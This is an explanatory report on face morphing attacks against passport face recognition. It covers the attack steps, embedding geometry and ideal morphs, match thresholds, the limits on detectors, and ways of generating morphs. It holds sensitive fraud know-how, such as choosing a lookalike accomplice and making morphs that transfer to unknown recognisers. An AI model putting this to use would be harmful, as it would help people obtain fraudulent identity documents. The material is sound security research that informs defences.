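# Can face morphing attacks on face recognition be fully stopped, and would human examiners notice better morphs?

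## How a morphing attack works and what is in doubt

A face morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people and can pass as a picture of either. In a morphing attack, two people get a morph into an official identity document, usually a passport, so that both can travel on it. The attack works against face recognition software and often against the officials who check passport photos. Researchers at the University of Bologna first demonstrated it in 2014. Governments and standards bodies have worked on countermeasures since, but nobody has settled whether any combination of them can stop the attack completely.

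The chip in a modern passport holds a digital copy of the holder's photograph. At an automated border gate, a camera photographs the traveller, and a recogniser (software that accepts two face images as the same person if they are similar enough) compares the new image with the copy in the chip. This check assumes that the photograph in the chip shows only one person.

### The attack step by step

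The attack needs an impostor who cannot safely travel under their own name, for instance because the police are looking for them, and an accomplice with a clean record who is willing to share a passport. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues, 2020) describes four steps. First, the impostor finds an accomplice, preferably one who looks similar. Second, somebody makes a morph of their two faces. Third, the accomplice applies for a passport with the morph as the photo. Fourth, the impostor uses the passport.

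The attack depends on getting the photo approved at the application, where nothing need look wrong. In most countries the applicant brings a printed photo, while New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland accepted uploaded files for renewals, according to *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2020). The officer compares the photo with the accomplice who is applying, sees a good likeness and approves it. Printing and scanning a small photo also helps the attackers because it hides many of the fine flaws that morphing leaves, as *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (Ferrara and Franco, 2022) explains.

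The passport is real, but the officer who issued it was deceived. Nobody has tampered with it, so it passes every optical and electronic integrity check at the gate, as Ferrara and Franco point out. Ngan and Grother (2025) call such documents "fraudulently obtained genuine" in *FATE MORPH Part 4B*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At the border, the impostor's live face matches the morph and the gate opens. The border log records the accomplice's details, Venkatesh and colleagues note, so the impostor's criminal history never comes up. The accomplice can also keep using the passport.

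*Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives two conditions for a morph to succeed. It must look very like the applicant, with no visible defects, to convince a human examiner, and it must match both people in the recogniser. These conditions conflict to some extent. A morph weighted towards the accomplice is more likely to get past the passport officer, but in Ferrara and Franco's tests such morphs matched both people far less often than evenly balanced ones. Choosing a similar-looking accomplice eases the conflict. Ngan and Grother write that an alert official would probably notice a morph of a man and a woman, but would find it much harder to spot one of two people of the same sex and similar age and race, and harder still if the two were siblings or twins.

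### Poisoning the reference photograph

Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, classify morphing as a poisoning attack. Someone who wants to defeat a face-checking system can avoid it, disguise their live face, or poison the system by corrupting the stored pairs of face and name on which it relies. In the crudest form of poisoning, the attacker files their own photo under somebody else's name. That should be difficult, because the two people look different and issuing offices check the pairing, for example by asking a trusted person to vouch for the likeness. A morph gets round this safeguard because it is a good likeness of the person named, so anyone who vouches for it can do so honestly.

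Andrews and colleagues use a wider term, multiple-identity image (MII), for any stored image that matches more than one person. Morphs are the main kind, but an unaltered photograph of a lookalike also counts.

A morphing attack corrupts only one reference photograph and leaves the trained model untouched, whereas "data poisoning" in machine learning usually means tampering with a model's training data. Engineers have no bug to patch, because the recogniser measures how alike two images are, and the two images really are alike. Keeping the recogniser secret also helps little. Andrews and colleagues found that images made with the help of one recogniser often fooled others, and concluded that securing the software is not a sufficient defence.

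### Where someone could catch it

There are two places to catch a morph: the issuing office and the border.

The issuing office has the submitted photo and perhaps the accomplice at the counter. A passport officer looks at the photo, and software can check it too. Single-image morphing attack detection (S-MAD) judges whether a photo is a morph from that photo alone, usually by searching for traces that morphing methods leave in an image. If the application is a renewal, the office also holds earlier photos of the applicant. Staff can compare old and new with an ordinary face recogniser and look for an oddly weak match. They can also search the new photo against the whole database, which Ngan and Grother point out may turn up the other contributor if that person has ever applied for a document.

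The border has better evidence because the traveller is there in person. A guard or an automated gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photo, but a morph is made to pass that comparison, so a further check is needed. Differential detection (D-MAD) judges whether a photo is a morph by comparing it with a trusted photo of the person presenting it. It looks for signs that a second person is mixed in, whereas a face recogniser checks only whether the two photos are similar enough to accept. An issuing office can also use differential detection if it trusts its earlier photos of the applicant.

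The trusted photo usually shows the accomplice at the issuing office and the impostor at the border, so Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, score their detector separately for the two situations. If the morph looks more like the accomplice, the comparison is harder at the office.

### How a recogniser decides

A recogniser does not compare pixels directly. A neural network turns each face image into a list of numbers called an embedding; the networks that Andrews and colleagues studied produce 128 or 256 numbers per face. The software scales each list to length one, which makes it a point on a sphere. (The sphere has a great many dimensions, but an ordinary globe will do as a mental picture.) Two photos of one person should land fairly close together and photos of different people far apart. To compare photos with embeddings p and q, the software computes the angle between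 them,

θ(p, q) = arccos(p · q),

where p · q means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the angle is no larger than a set threshold, the recogniser accepts the two photos as the same person.

Any practical threshold leads to some errors, because people age, change their hair and stand in bad light. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the recogniser accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects.

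An invented example shows how false matches and false non-matches trade off. Suppose the threshold is 65 degrees. A tester runs 10,000 pairs of photos of different people, and 10 pairs come out under 65 degrees, a false match rate of 0.1%. The tester then runs 1,000 pairs that each show one person twice, and 30 come out over 65 degrees, a false non-match rate of 3%. Those rates would be acceptable at a European border, since Ferrara and Franco report that the guidelines of Frontex, the EU's border agency, call for a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate below 5%. If the threshold were tightened to 55 degrees, false matches might fall to 1 in 10,000, but perhaps 120 of the 1,000 same-person pairs would fail, and the queue at the gate would become unmanageable.

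Next put a morph in the passport. Say its embedding lies 50 degrees from the accomplice's live photo and 60 degrees from the impostor's. At the 65-degree threshold both people get through. At 55 degrees the impostor is stuck, along with 12% of honest travellers. (Angles like these are plausible because the faces of two strangers typically lie about 90 degrees apart, so an image exactly midway between them lies about 45 degrees from each.)

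An attack succeeds only if both angles fall within the threshold, so the larger angle determines whether it works. The mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR) is the share of morphs that a recogniser matches to both contributing people. If 120 out of 200 morphs match both people, the MMPMR is 60%.

The false match rate is a very poor guide to the MMPMR because testers calculate it from pairs of strangers who happen to look alike, not from images built to match. Marriott and colleagues set two recognisers to a false match rate of one in 100,000. One matched 1.99% of a set of generated morphs (morphs synthesised by a neural network) to both people, and the other matched 2.96%, about two to three thousand times the false match rate. They compared the morphs with the photos used to make them, which makes the attack look somewhat more effective. Even though Ferrara and Franco used other photos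 of the same people, three commercial recognisers at the looser Frontex setting matched between 42% and 99% of their morphs to both people, depending on the product and the set of morphs. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, since the morphs and thresholds differ, but both studies found recognisers much less secure against morphs than against strangers.

Morph detectors have two error rates of their own: the morph miss rate, which is the share of morphs a detector passes as genuine, and the false detection rate, which is the share of genuine photos it flags as morphs. The leaderboard on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page compares detectors by their miss rates at a false detection rate of 0.3%. An example shows why the false detection rate has to be so low. Suppose a passport office receives 10,000 applications in a day, ten of them with morphs (an invented figure, since Ngan and Grother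 say the real prevalence is unknown). At a false detection rate of 0.3%, the detector flags about 30 honest applicants. If its miss rate is 40%, it also flags six of the morphs and misses four. Staff then have to investigate 36 cases to find six morphs, and the office still issues four fraudulent passports.

### From "The Magic Passport" to the doubt of 2019

*Face Morphing Attacks*, by Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, traces the idea of a morphing attack to a 2004 conference talk by Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham, and to a 2009 international standard that listed morphed face images planted in a reference database as a vulnerability. Neither prompted much work. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni demonstrated the attack in *The Magic Passport* (2014). By Venkatesh and colleagues' count, the experiment used only 14 morphs made from photos of eight people, but it showed that commercial recognisers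 would accept a morph for both of its contributors. A research field then grew up around making and detecting morphs.

Andrews and colleagues complained in 2019 that this field had concentrated on detection and hardly asked why the attack works. They offered an explanation based on the angles between embeddings, but concluded that "It is unclear whether MIIs can be completely defended against". They thought it unlikely that a human expert would mistake any of their own images for the people in them, since the images had ghostly double edges or lacked detail around the face, but they were not confident that this would hold for better generators. The doubt about defence remains, at least for recognisers. NIST's Mei Ngan told a workshop in May 2026 that the most accurate ones are still highly susceptible to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on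 operational morph detection*.

"Completely defended against" bundles together several things that could each succeed or fail separately. Marriott and colleagues list three lines of defence, namely better recognition, morph detection and control over how the photo is taken. With the human examiner added, the doubt comes apart into four questions:

- Can a recogniser reject every morph? Strictly speaking a morph shows neither person, so a sharp enough recogniser would turn both away. The trouble is that it must still accept honest travellers whose photos are years old.
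- Can a detector flag every morph, including those from methods missing from its training data? Andrews and colleagues were pessimistic about detectors trained on known examples. One built on the morphs of 2019 might work until 2020, they guessed, and would probably fail in 2021.
- Can people notice morphs, and would they still notice them if the visible flaws disappeared?
- Can issuing procedures keep morphs out? The main candidate is trusted capture, which means taking the document photo under the issuing authority's control, so that the applicant cannot supply an altered one. Even a perfect version would leave the lookalikes, who are part of the 2019 doubt but need no morph at all.

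The answers also depend on what counts as success. Morphing attacks are fully stopped only if no morph of any two people, made by any current or future method, ever gets past the checks. No finite set of tests can prove this, because a single untested morph that got through would disprove it. Field records cannot prove it either, because successful attacks normally go unnoticed and unrecorded.

Making attacks rare or difficult is much easier than stopping them all. It only requires that most morphs fail, or that the accomplice has to take risks few people would accept. Ngan and Grother say that trusted capture can reduce the threat "significantly", but they don't claim that it can eliminate it. By this standard, a mediocre detector can also be worth having. NIST's evaluation report observes that a detector that missed many morphs but raised no false alarms would still be better than none.

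## What theory rules out and what it leaves possible

Mathematics can settle parts of the question that tests cannot. Without making any images, researchers can calculate where on a recogniser's sphere the best possible morph would lie and which thresholds would stop it. A separate statistical result limits the share of morphs that any detector can catch.

### The ideal morph

Call the embeddings of the accomplice's and the impostor's reference photos p and q, and the angle between them φ. The photo in the passport has some embedding m. Since the larger of the two angles to m decides the attack, the attackers want to make it as small as they can. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, define their target accordingly:

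m* = the point m for which max[θ(p, m), θ(q, m)] is smallest.

Angles on a sphere obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a route from p to q by way of m is never shorter than the direct route. Whatever m is, then,

θ(p, m) + θ(q, m) ≥ φ,

and at least one of the two angles must be φ/2 or more. The best the attackers can hope for is φ/2 on both sides, and only the midpoint of the shortest arc from p to q achieves that. To find the midpoint, add the two embeddings entry by entry and rescale the result to length one:

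m* = (p + q) / ‖p + q‖.

The cosine of the angle between p and m* is p · (p + q) divided by ‖p + q‖, which equals (1 + cos φ) / (2 cos(φ/2)) and simplifies to cos(φ/2). So m* lies at an angle of φ/2 from p and, by symmetry, from q. On a globe, if p is at the North Pole and q is on the equator, the ideal morph is at 45 degrees north on the meridian that joins them.

Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, reach the same formula from a slightly different definition, which minimises the sum of the two distances instead of the larger one. This works because they measure distance by the cosine. If they had summed angles, every point on the arc between the two people would have given the same minimum, including the two ends, which are useless for a morphing attack.

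They also call the ideal embedding "in principle only a theoretical construct". It is a list of numbers, and an attacker still has to find an image that produces it. The derivation doesn't guarantee that such an image exists, or that it would look like the accomplice or even like a photograph. Kelly and colleagues point out that many different images share roughly the same embedding, because a recogniser is supposed to ignore things like background and expression. This gives attackers many possible images to aim for. But the ideal embedding also depends on the recogniser, so an image that is ideal for one recogniser may not be ideal for the one used at the border.

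### How often an ideal attack would succeed

Andrews and colleagues measured the angles between face photos in three publicly available recognisers, using two collections. VGGFace2 consists of pictures from the web with widely varying poses and lighting. From Color FERET they kept frontal portraits of 993 people, taken in a semi-controlled setting between 1993 and 1996. Photos of different people lay close to 90 degrees apart, while photos of the same person lay around 40 to 60 degrees apart, which is surprisingly far for a system that works. The ideal morph, at about 45 degrees from each person's reference photo, is therefore about as close to it as another genuine photo of that person would be.

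The angles between strangers' embeddings also vary very little, because almost any two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If faces were scattered evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the angles would average 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 1/√d radians, or about 5 degrees for a 128-number embedding. (Andrews and colleagues give 1/d, apparently by mistake.) Real faces are not quite so evenly spread.

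Next they simulated the attack. For each person they took one photo as the reference and another as the live image. They paired people at random, computed the midpoint of each pair's reference embeddings, and checked whether it lay within the match threshold of both live images. At a threshold set for a 0.1% false match rate, about 95% of these ideal attacks succeeded on the controlled portraits and about 40% on the web photos. They generated no images, so these figures assume a perfect generator.

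The gap between 95% and 40% comes from the live photos, which the gate has not yet taken when the accomplice applies for the passport. The attackers can only centre the morph on the reference photos and hope that the live photos fall nearby.

A simple model shows how much this matters. It is an idealisation. Take two people exactly 90 degrees apart, and suppose that each person's live photo has drifted by an angle d from the reference photo, in a direction that has nothing to do with the other person. The live embedding is then cos(d) · p + sin(d) · u, where u is perpendicular to both p and q. Multiplying by the ideal morph makes the u term vanish, and the cosine of the angle between live face and morph is

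cos(d) × cos(45°) = cos(d) × 0.707.

| Drift between reference and live photo | Live face to an honest passport photo | Live face to the ideal morph |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 45° |
| 20° | 20° | 48° |
| 40° | 40° | 57° |
| 50° | 50° | 63° |
| 60° | 60° | 69° |

Suppose the threshold is 60 degrees. If the drift is 20 degrees, which is typical of two careful portraits in this toy model, the morph lies about 48 degrees away and passes easily. If the drift is 50 degrees, the morph lies about 63 degrees away and fails.

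In every row, though, the morph is further away than the honest photo. If everybody drifted by the same amount, an operator could put the threshold between the two and stop every ideal morph of strangers without rejecting any honest travellers. But people drift by different amounts, and the threshold has to allow for the worst honest photos. To admit honest travellers who have drifted by 60 degrees, it must be at least 60, and at that setting an ideal morph works for any pair in which neither person has drifted by more than 45.

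The 40% success rate for ideal morphs is less reassuring than it looks. At the same threshold, the three recognisers accepted only 82% to 84% of same-person pairs of web photos. If two honest travellers passed or failed independently, both would get through about 70% of the time, so the ideal morph's rate was more than half that of two genuine passports. Andrews and colleagues also paired people at random, often across sex and ethnicity, which a sensible attacker would avoid. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) found that recognisers were more vulnerable to real morphs of people chosen for their similar embeddings than to morphs of random pairs. The geometry predicts this, because closer embeddings have a smaller φ and so a smaller φ/2.

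The 95%, on the other hand, may be somewhat high for passports. Andrews and colleagues set the threshold on the web photos and also used it for the controlled portraits, but the right threshold depends a good deal on the pictures used to set it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), which studies a different kind of attack, reports that the right cosine threshold for one recogniser was 0.288 on tightly cropped faces but 0.402 on whole images (73 and 66 degrees), because whole images of different people look more alike when they share a background and framing. Portraits from one photographic programme could also look more alike, in which case a threshold set on them would have been stricter and stopped more attacks. The portraits also span about three years at most, whereas a passport photo may be ten years old. A reasonable guess is that the success rate of ideal attacks on real passports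 would fall between the two figures, and nearer the upper one while the photo is recent.

Kelly and colleagues chose 506 pairs of similar-looking people with neutral expressions, set three recognisers to a false match rate below 0.1%, and computed the theoretical worst-case morph for each pair. This morph matched both people in every pair, on all three recognisers. The sample is small and the pairs favour the attackers, but real attackers would also choose a pair that favours them.

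### The threshold that would stop every morph

The triangle inequality also helps defenders. Applied to the two live faces instead of the two reference photos, it implies that **no image can match both people if the threshold is below half the angle between their live faces**. This limit holds however the image was made, so better generators cannot get round it. A recogniser must map every image to a point on the sphere, whether it is a landmark morph, a generated one, a photo of a third person or a pattern of noise, and no point on the sphere is close enough to both live faces.

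For two strangers at 90 degrees, the threshold would have to be below 45 degrees. Measured same-person photos centre on 40 to 60 degrees, so that setting would reject a large share of honest travellers, and most of them if their photos varied as much as web pictures do. When Andrews and colleagues tightened the false match rate on web photos from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the share of same-person pairs that the recognisers rejected rose from 16–18% to 39–50%, and some of their actual morphs still got through. Those recognisers date from 2019 and the photos were difficult, so a current product at a well-lit gate would reject fewer people. But an operator who set the threshold anywhere near 45 degrees with recognisers like these would far exceed Frontex's 5% limit on false rejections.

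A threshold just under 45 degrees wouldn't protect everybody either. At a threshold t, the guarantee covers only pairs whose live faces are more than 2t apart, so the share of uncovered pairs equals the recogniser's false match rate at a threshold of 2t. On an evenly spread 128-dimensional sphere (again an idealisation), a threshold of 44 degrees leaves out about 35% of all pairs of strangers, and one of 40 degrees about 2.5%. Even at 2.5%, an impostor looking for an accomplice would need to consider only about 40 strangers on average to find an uncovered match. An attack using an uncovered pair could still fail, since at the 40-degree threshold a pair exactly 80 degrees apart would need a perfect morph and no drift. But a defence that stops every attack has to cover the closest pairs too.

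By this argument, a threshold alone cannot provide a complete defence. As long as the false match rate is above zero, some pairs of people lie within the threshold of each other, so an ordinary photo of either person already works as a multiple-identity image.

### Why pushing people further apart does not help

A better recogniser could do little to move a morph further from the two people it combines, because recognisers already place different people almost as far apart on average as they can. The squared length of the sum of n people's unit-length embeddings cannot be negative, and expanding it shows that the average cosine between different people cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). For 1,000 people that is −0.001, an angle of 90.06 degrees. Two people can be as much as 180 degrees apart, but 90 degrees is effectively the most that a recogniser can achieve on average across a large population.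 A morph midway between two people who are 90 degrees apart is 45 degrees from each.

Andrews and colleagues make the same point about training methods that force different people apart. They argue that these methods make two random people more likely to end up perpendicular, which puts the ideal morph almost exactly 45 degrees from each. Such methods may also allow a lower threshold, which would stop some morphs. But to reject the ideal morph, a recogniser has to bring photos of the same person closer together. Experiments are needed to show whether training can do that without harming performance on new faces.

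Even a recogniser that managed it would need a different threshold to benefit, because operators normally set the threshold from different-person pairs alone, regardless of how close together the photos of one person lie. They choose a false match rate, rank all the different-person comparisons by similarity and put the threshold where the chosen share is accepted. At very strict settings, a few of the most similar pairs determine the threshold, as *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) explains. If faces are spread evenly over the 128-dimensional sphere, a false match rate of 0.1% gives a threshold of about 74 degrees. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes a prototype recogniser built specifically to have a strict threshold, but its threshold at the same false match rate was still a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4, or roughly 66 to 73 degrees.

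Suppose engineers improve a recogniser until the typical drift falls from 50 degrees to 20, and the border agency keeps the same false match rate, so the threshold stays around 70 degrees. Honest travellers have an easier time, but the ideal morph also moves closer, from 63 degrees away to 48, which makes the attack easier. *TetraLoss* (2024) calls this pattern the "morphing attack paradox", and the University of Twente's *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Morphing*, a summary of Una Kelly's doctoral research, describes it as a trade-off. It is partly a matter of choice, because with a drift of 20 degrees an agency could lower its threshold to 40 and stop ideal morphs of perpendicular strangers without turning away honest travellers, provided very few of them drifted by more than 40.

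### Siblings and twins

The half-angle condition is harder to meet when the two people look more alike. If two sisters' faces are 60 degrees apart (an invented figure), their ideal morph is 30 degrees from each, and only a threshold below 30 degrees is sure to stop it. A threshold that strict would also reject nearly all honest travellers.

Identical twins can often pass as each other in face recognition without a morph. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 NIST evaluation in which testers set each algorithm's threshold to a false match rate of one in 10,000 among people who were not twins. At those thresholds, most of the algorithms accepted one identical twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time, and the best did so 47.5% of the time.

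Zang and colleagues' experiments suggest that recognisers miss details that could tell twins apart. In over half of their 80 pairs of celebrity twins, a mole or other mark distinguishes the two. When they edited such a mark out of one twin's photos, the embeddings barely changed, so the recogniser had made little use of it. One possible reason is that developers commonly train recognisers on mirror-image copies of each photo, which trains a network to disregard which side of the face a mole is on. However, retraining without the mirror images made no significant difference, and Zang and colleagues also point to the shortage of twins in training data. People do use these marks. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, which Zang and colleagues describe, 25 people with unlimited viewing time judged whether two photos showed one person or a pair of twins, and were right 93% of the time on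 average.

The half-angle condition is specific to one recogniser and its sphere. A recogniser that took account of moles could place the same two people further apart, so no theorem about faces shows that twins, or the two people blended in a morph, must remain indistinguishable.

### The most that a detector can catch

A morph detector could in principle catch a morph that any recogniser would accept. How often it can do so depends on how much morphs differ from genuine photos.

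Statisticians use the total variation distance to measure how much two populations differ. Any group of photos, such as those with a faint double edge along the jaw, contains some share of all morphs and some share of all genuine photos. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two shares across all possible groups. It is 0 if morphs and genuine photos have exactly the same distribution, and 1 if some group contains every morph and no genuine photo.

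A detector at a fixed setting amounts to a choice of group, namely the photos it flags. The gap between the share of morphs it catches and its false detection rate therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance, which gives

share of morphs caught ≤ false detection rate + total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.3 and the passport office tolerates a 1% false detection rate, no detector can catch more than 31% of the morphs, regardless of how much computing power it uses or how well its network is designed.

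A hypothetical example shows a detector reaching this limit. Suppose the only useful clue is how clean a photo looks. Among genuine photos, 70% are clean, 29% slightly soft and 1% oddly blended, while the figures for morphs are 40%, 29% and 31%. The distance is 0.3. A detector that flags every oddly blended photo catches 31% of morphs with 1% false detections, which is the formula's maximum. If the office insists on 0.3% false detections, the formula's maximum is 30.3%, but the best detector can only flag three in ten of the oddly blended photos at random, which catches about 9% of morphs. The formula gives an upper limit, and at the strict settings passport offices need, the best possible detector may catch far fewer morphs than that.

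The same inequality appears in work on computer-generated images. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives it in this form and traces it to Le Cam's lemma, a textbook result on telling two distributions apart. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) cites it as a known fact about hypothesis tests. The argument doesn't depend on what the images show, so it also holds for morphs. For the extreme case where generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detector could be right more often than someone who always guessed the more common kind. In a passport office with ten morphs among 10,000 applications, that guess would mean approving every application, which would be 99.9% accurate but catch no morphs.

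More optimistically, *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* argues that generated images can always be distinguished from real ones because the two distributions always differ by some positive amount. That is a hypothesis about generators, and their developers are trying to shrink the difference. A positive difference may also be too small to be useful. With a distance of 0.02 and a false detection rate of 0.3%, a detector can catch at most 2.3% of morphs.

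Nobody can calculate the distance for real morphs, because that would require knowing how likely every possible passport photo is, both among genuine photos and among morphs. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026), which proves a version of the limit, notes that the formula does not estimate these distributions or guarantee that a trained detector will find the best rule. For crude morphs with ghostly edges, the distance may be close to 1, in which case the ceiling hardly limits detection. The result shows how detection would fail if morphs became good enough, but it cannot show that they will become that good.

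The limit applies to a detector designed with full knowledge of both distributions, an assumption that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out in earlier work on AI-written text. Real morph detectors are at a further disadvantage because their developers have samples from known methods, and attackers may use another. The office also can't build up confidence over many photos, because an accomplice submits only one. When the distance between the distributions is δ, reliable detection takes a number of independent samples that grows like 1/δ², according to a result by Chakraborty and colleagues that the same paper reports.

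*Rethinking Visual Provenance* includes a proof that passing two populations of images through the same process can never increase the total variation distance between them. So if a passport office prints, scans and compresses every photo alike, the best possible detector will do no better than it would on the original images, and may well do worse. The proof requires the process to be the same for both populations. If only the attackers used an unusual printer, its traces might reveal the morphs.

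### Why a second photo can only add information

The same result explains the appeal of differential detection, which uses a trusted photo as well as the document photo. Discarding the trusted photo treats genuine cases and attacks alike, so it cannot increase the distance between them. The best possible differential detector is therefore at least as good as the best possible single-image detector.

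A detector that also has a trusted photo of the impostor may do far better than one that sees only the passport photo. A morph that is perfect in the sense of the previous section looks exactly like a genuine photo of a third person who happens not to exist, so a single-image detector has no way to identify it. With the second photo, the detector can compare the two faces. In the model with 20 degrees of drift, an honest traveller lies 20 degrees from their passport photo and the impostor lies 48 degrees from the morph, so the angle is enough to tell them apart. If drift varies widely from person to person, the two cases overlap again and the detector has to look for something subtler than the angle, but the second photo still gives it a chance of catching the morph that a single-image detector doesn't have.

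This holds for the best possible detectors, but a particular differential detector can easily do worse than a particular single-image one, for example because its developers had too few pairs of photos to train it on or because it relies too much on lighting. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* similarly distinguishes the information in an image from the accuracy of an actual program, noting that preprocessing adds no information but often helps a practical classifier.

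### Photographs with nothing to find

There is already a way to get a multiple-identity image without leaving any traces. Andrews and colleagues tried a method they call gallery search, in which the attacker looks through a large collection of real photographs for the one whose embedding comes closest to both people, again judging by the larger of the two angles. The result is an unaltered photo of a third person who resembles them both, so it has no blending or generator fingerprint to detect.

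For each of 10,000 random pairs of people, they searched about 2.8 million photos for one that would match both. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the photo they found matched live images of both people in 8.6% of cases when they attacked the same recogniser they had used for the search, and in 3.8% and 1.4% of cases when they attacked their two other recognisers. With the first recogniser, half of the attempts succeeded at a false match rate of 1%, and fewer than one in a hundred succeeded at 0.01%.

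Andrews and colleagues estimated that reaching 50% at the 0.1% setting would take a gallery of about a billion faces, which they thought "somewhat impractical, albeit far from impossible". The estimate extrapolates more than 300-fold from their own gallery, so it deserves some caution. Their 2.8 million photos also show only 8,631 people, and a gallery with as many photos but far more people might have done better. Even so, good matches are scarce. Gallery search needs somebody who looks like two people at once, and Zang and colleagues cite a study by Sami and colleagues that found unrelated lookalikes to be "quite rare" in its data sets.

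An officer at the counter who compared the photos found by gallery search with the accomplice might well also have objected. Andrews and colleagues describe the photos as resembling the two people only at a rudimentary level, with some far off, especially where the pair differed in sex or ethnicity. Gallery search defeats only one kind of defence, the search for traces of manipulation. The officer can still compare faces, a differential detector can still compare photos, and a search of the passport database could turn up the third person.

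For the same reason, neither the geometry nor the limit on detectors implies that a whole issuing process must fail. The geometry describes one comparison by one recogniser and assumes that the attackers may choose any image. The limit on detectors applies to the evidence the detector receives, and an office can always collect more. Under trusted capture, the attackers cannot choose m, which has to be the accomplice's own face, so the attack works only if the impostor already matches the accomplice. At a false match rate of 0.1%, about one stranger in a thousand would match.

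## How close generated morphs come to the ideal

How close a generated morph comes to the ideal depends on the method and on whether the attackers have a copy of the recogniser they want to fool. Since 2019, researchers have closed nearly all of the gap between generated and ideal morphs for recognisers they have a copy of. They have closed much of it for unfamiliar recognisers, but the oldest method, which blends two photographs, still fools those about as often as any newer method.

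The success rates below are MMPMRs at a threshold set for a 0.1% false match rate, except where the text gives another rate.

### Four families of methods

Software makes a landmark morph by locating matching points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes, moving them to their average positions and then averaging the colours. The method needs no access to a recogniser and does not optimise anything that a recogniser measures. It works because a picture halfway between two faces usually has an embedding roughly halfway between theirs.

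A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic pictures by training against a second network that learns to pick out the fakes. It generates each face from an internal code. To make a morph, researchers find a code for each person, average the two codes and let the GAN generate the result. Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel point out in *On the Generation of Face Morphs by Inversion of Optimal Morph Embeddings* that the average code is halfway in overall appearance, including hair and lighting, which is not the same as halfway in identity. In their tests on FRGC, a standard collection of portraits, only 4% of morphs made by plain averaging fooled one recogniser and 10% fooled another. Averaging a more flexible kind of code raised these figures to 60% and 68%. A method called MIPGAN, which also adjusts the code until a recogniser scores the picture as similar to both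 people, reached 73% and 76%.

Inversion starts from the midpoint embedding, which the attackers compute and feed to a network that turns embeddings back into faces. Building this network normally requires full access to the recogniser that produced the embeddings, so attackers without the border's software have to use a freely available recogniser and hope that the resulting morphs also work against the border's.

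Diffusion models begin with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *Greedy-DiM*, let a recogniser guide the steps. At each one, their program estimates the finished face, measures its distances a and b from the two people, and changes the step to reduce the score

a + b + |a − b|.

Adding the difference between two numbers to their sum gives twice the larger one, so this score equals 2 × max(a, b). The search therefore minimises the same quantity that defines the ideal morph, but it works on a picture instead of a point on the sphere. Other diffusion methods skip the search and closely resemble inversion. They blend the two identities first, then pass the blend to a generator trained to draw a face from an identity.

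### Why a secret recogniser is not enough

Andrews and colleagues compared inversion with landmark blending on the same 10,000 random pairs of people from the Color FERET portraits. They built their inversion network on one recogniser, then attacked that recogniser, a closely related one that shared most of its training, and a third with a different design.

| Recogniser attacked | Inversion, at 0.1% false matches | Landmark, at 0.1% | Inversion, at 0.01% | Landmark, at 0.01% |
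|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for inversion | 77% | 37% | 40% | 15% |
| Its sibling | 71% | 44% | 34% | 19% |
| The unrelated one | 54% | 66% | 21% | 43% |

An ideal generator would have succeeded about 95% of the time on these portraits at the 0.1% setting. Inversion reached about four-fifths of that rate against the recogniser it was built on.

The bottom row is the main evidence for Andrews and colleagues' conclusion about secrecy. Attackers who had never had access to the third recogniser fooled it with more than half of their inverted morphs. Landmark blending did better, working two-thirds of the time, and keeping the software secret offers no protection against it because the method doesn't use a recogniser.

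The 54% deserves some caution because both designs, including the "unrelated" recogniser, had learned partly from the same large collection of celebrity photos. A commercial product trained on private data might be harder to fool. The fall from 77% to 54% also understates how much secrecy protects against inversion, because inversion did worse against the third recogniser even though the landmark morphs show that it was easier to fool.

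### Inverting the midpoint

In 2021, Kelly and colleagues aimed for the ideal more directly. Their network takes the midpoint embedding and a summary of everything else in one person's photo, such as pose and background. They trained it to produce a picture that resembles that person pixel by pixel but has an embedding close to the midpoint. If that person is the accomplice, the morph looks like the accomplice to a human, although the recogniser processes it as a mixture of two people. After training, they improved each morph individually by adjusting the network's input over 200 rounds.

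The method was tested on 506 pairs of similar-looking people. On the recogniser used to build it, every morph matched both people, and the measured angles were very close to those of the theoretical worst case. On two recognisers not used to build it, the individually adjusted morphs succeeded 43% and 61% of the time, up from 34% and 48% before adjustment. Ordinary landmark morphs of the same pairs did better, at 63% and 85%.

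By the end of the 200 rounds, further adjustment still improved scores on the known recogniser but no longer helped on the other two. This would be expected if the method worked partly by exploiting peculiarities of the known recogniser. Colbois and colleagues describe it similarly, as adding an imperceptible signal from the second person to a picture of the first. Kelly and colleagues themselves called near-ideal morphs for unknown recognisers an open problem, and suggested aiming at the midpoints of several recognisers at once.

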